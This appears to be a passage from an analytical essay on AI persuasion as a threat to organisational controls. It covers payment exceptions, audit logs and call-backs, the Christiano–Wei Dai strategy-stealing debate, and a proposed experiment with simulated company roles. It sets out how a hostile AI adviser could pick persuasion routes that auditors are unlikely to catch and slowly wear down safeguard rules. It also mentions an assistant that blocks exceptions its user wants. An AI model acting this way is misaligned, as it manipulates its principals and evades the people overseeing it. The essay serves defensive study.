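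The adviser needn't be unusually persuasive to do this. People may follow it because it has usually been right and they can't easily check its reasoning. So dependence on AI is a danger even if the experiments overstate how persuasive AI is outside a paid survey.

Exceptions also leave traces if an organisation records them, while a bad decision made through the proper channels looks like any other decision. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and, whether or not it succeeds, exposes the persuader with probability *r*, which ends the campaign. The persuader can then expect 1/*r* attempts and *s*/*r* successes.

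| Route | *s* | *r* | Expected successes before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions that auditors review | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Exceptions that nobody reviews | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Argument for the decision | 20% | 2% | 10 |

These values are invented, but they show when the preference reverses. A thief who wants one large payment would choose the exception, because he cares about the 90%. An AI adviser whose goal is years of influence would argue for the decision if auditors read the exception log, and use exceptions otherwise. The Norwegian hospital whose log was too big to audit would be in the second row.

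Time locks and transfer caps apply automatically, so there is nobody to persuade when a request arrives. The persuader has to wait, split the payment into smaller ones, or persuade someone who can change the setting. As organisations automate routine checks, the people who write and change the rules become more attractive targets.

Getting access to the target is another obstacle. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital platforms restrict who can contact whom, and that their participants were paid to spend a median of 14 minutes in conversation. A busy finance director will mostly ignore 294-word messages from an unknown account. An urgent request is more likely to get a reply than a long argument, so an outsider again has more reason to seek an exception to the procedure than to argue about the decision. An assistant that staff consult every day doesn't face this obstacle.

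### Whether defenders can keep pace

Defenders could also use AI to phone the supplier about every payment, compare a new exception with thousands of old ones, or warn a victim during a call. In an experiment described in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants saw a simulated scam in which a caller posed as a prosecutor and accused them of involvement in a crime. One group received warnings from an AI that kept predicting what the caller would say next, and another received none. This method exposes callers who follow the predicted script, so it should work less well against an AI that improvises.

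Whether such tools will be enough is part of an older dispute about advanced AI in general. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considered a world where people control most resources but some AI systems have goals that conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-term influence, people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy and gain about as much.

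The reasoning comes from symmetric games. Suppose people, with the help of AI that shares their goals, hold 99% of the world's resources, and a hostile AI holds 1%. The people could form 99 groups, each as strong as the hostile AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, none should end up with less than the AI, so people together should keep about 99% of the influence. Christiano listed many ways this could fail, but still thought the assumption was a useful starting point.

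Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, replied in the comments that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An AI that respects its user's immediate wishes has to wait for her to see why something matters, while a hostile AI can plan years ahead without explaining itself. The user may not recognise that something, such as a reputation or a key position, is worth defending. The volunteer who ran xz probably didn't see Jia Tan's helpful fixes as the start of an attempt to take over the right to approve changes.

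Christiano might answer that the user can authorise her AI to guard such things for her without understanding each move. But then she has to trust its advice about long-term dangers over her own short-term judgement. Wei Dai objects that this conflicts with keeping the AI under her control. An assistant that blocks an exception its user wants protects her better against fraud, but it is also harder to overrule when it is wrong.

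Their dispute concerns influence over the long-term future, and it applies only partly to payments and passwords. An honest company defending a procedure can't usefully copy an AI's lies, but in one narrow respect it can keep pace without any AI, because a mandatory call-back works just as well against a more convincing caller.

Wei Dai's concern applies more strongly to whether the company will keep the rule. People at the company see the inconvenience of call-backs every day but not the fraud they prevent. A patient persuader could spend a year supplying true examples of delayed payments and annoyed suppliers until the board relaxed the rule for good reasons. To resist, the directors would have to see the value of a step that has apparently never caught a fraud.

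### An experiment that would decide the question

The experiments described here varied what the persuader said, who it was or how fast it wrote. The second petition experiment let the AI choose its techniques, but not whom to persuade. A direct test would let it choose whom to persuade.

Researchers could simulate a company in which paid participants play the chief executive, the finance director, the manager who grants exceptions and the committee that writes the rules. An AI persuader would try to obtain a harmful payment, with no instructions about whom to approach. In some sessions it could contact anyone, and in others only one of the four. Skilled human persuaders would attempt the same task.

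The sessions restricted to one target would measure how likely each route is to succeed, and the free sessions would show whether the AI finds the best one. A model that has learned mainly to answer questions and give reasons might not, and could keep arguing about the acquisition when a short message to the accounts manager would have worked. Researchers should also include genuine emergencies and honest requests, and fine participants for delaying good payments, so that participants can't succeed by refusing everything.

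The experiment should randomly vary how strict the company's exception path is, whether anyone reviews the log, and whether the persuader plays one round or many. If the route-choice argument is right, AI persuaders will seek exceptions when the path is loose and target the decision-maker or the rules when it is strict. If AI advisers are the greater danger, persuaders that start as the chief executive's trusted assistant will rarely ask for an exception.

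About 200 independent free sessions would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% preference for one route from an even split. Runs of a single model are not fully independent, so the researchers would need several models from different developers. They would also have to repeat the test as models improve, because a persuader that ignores the exception path now may later learn to look for it.
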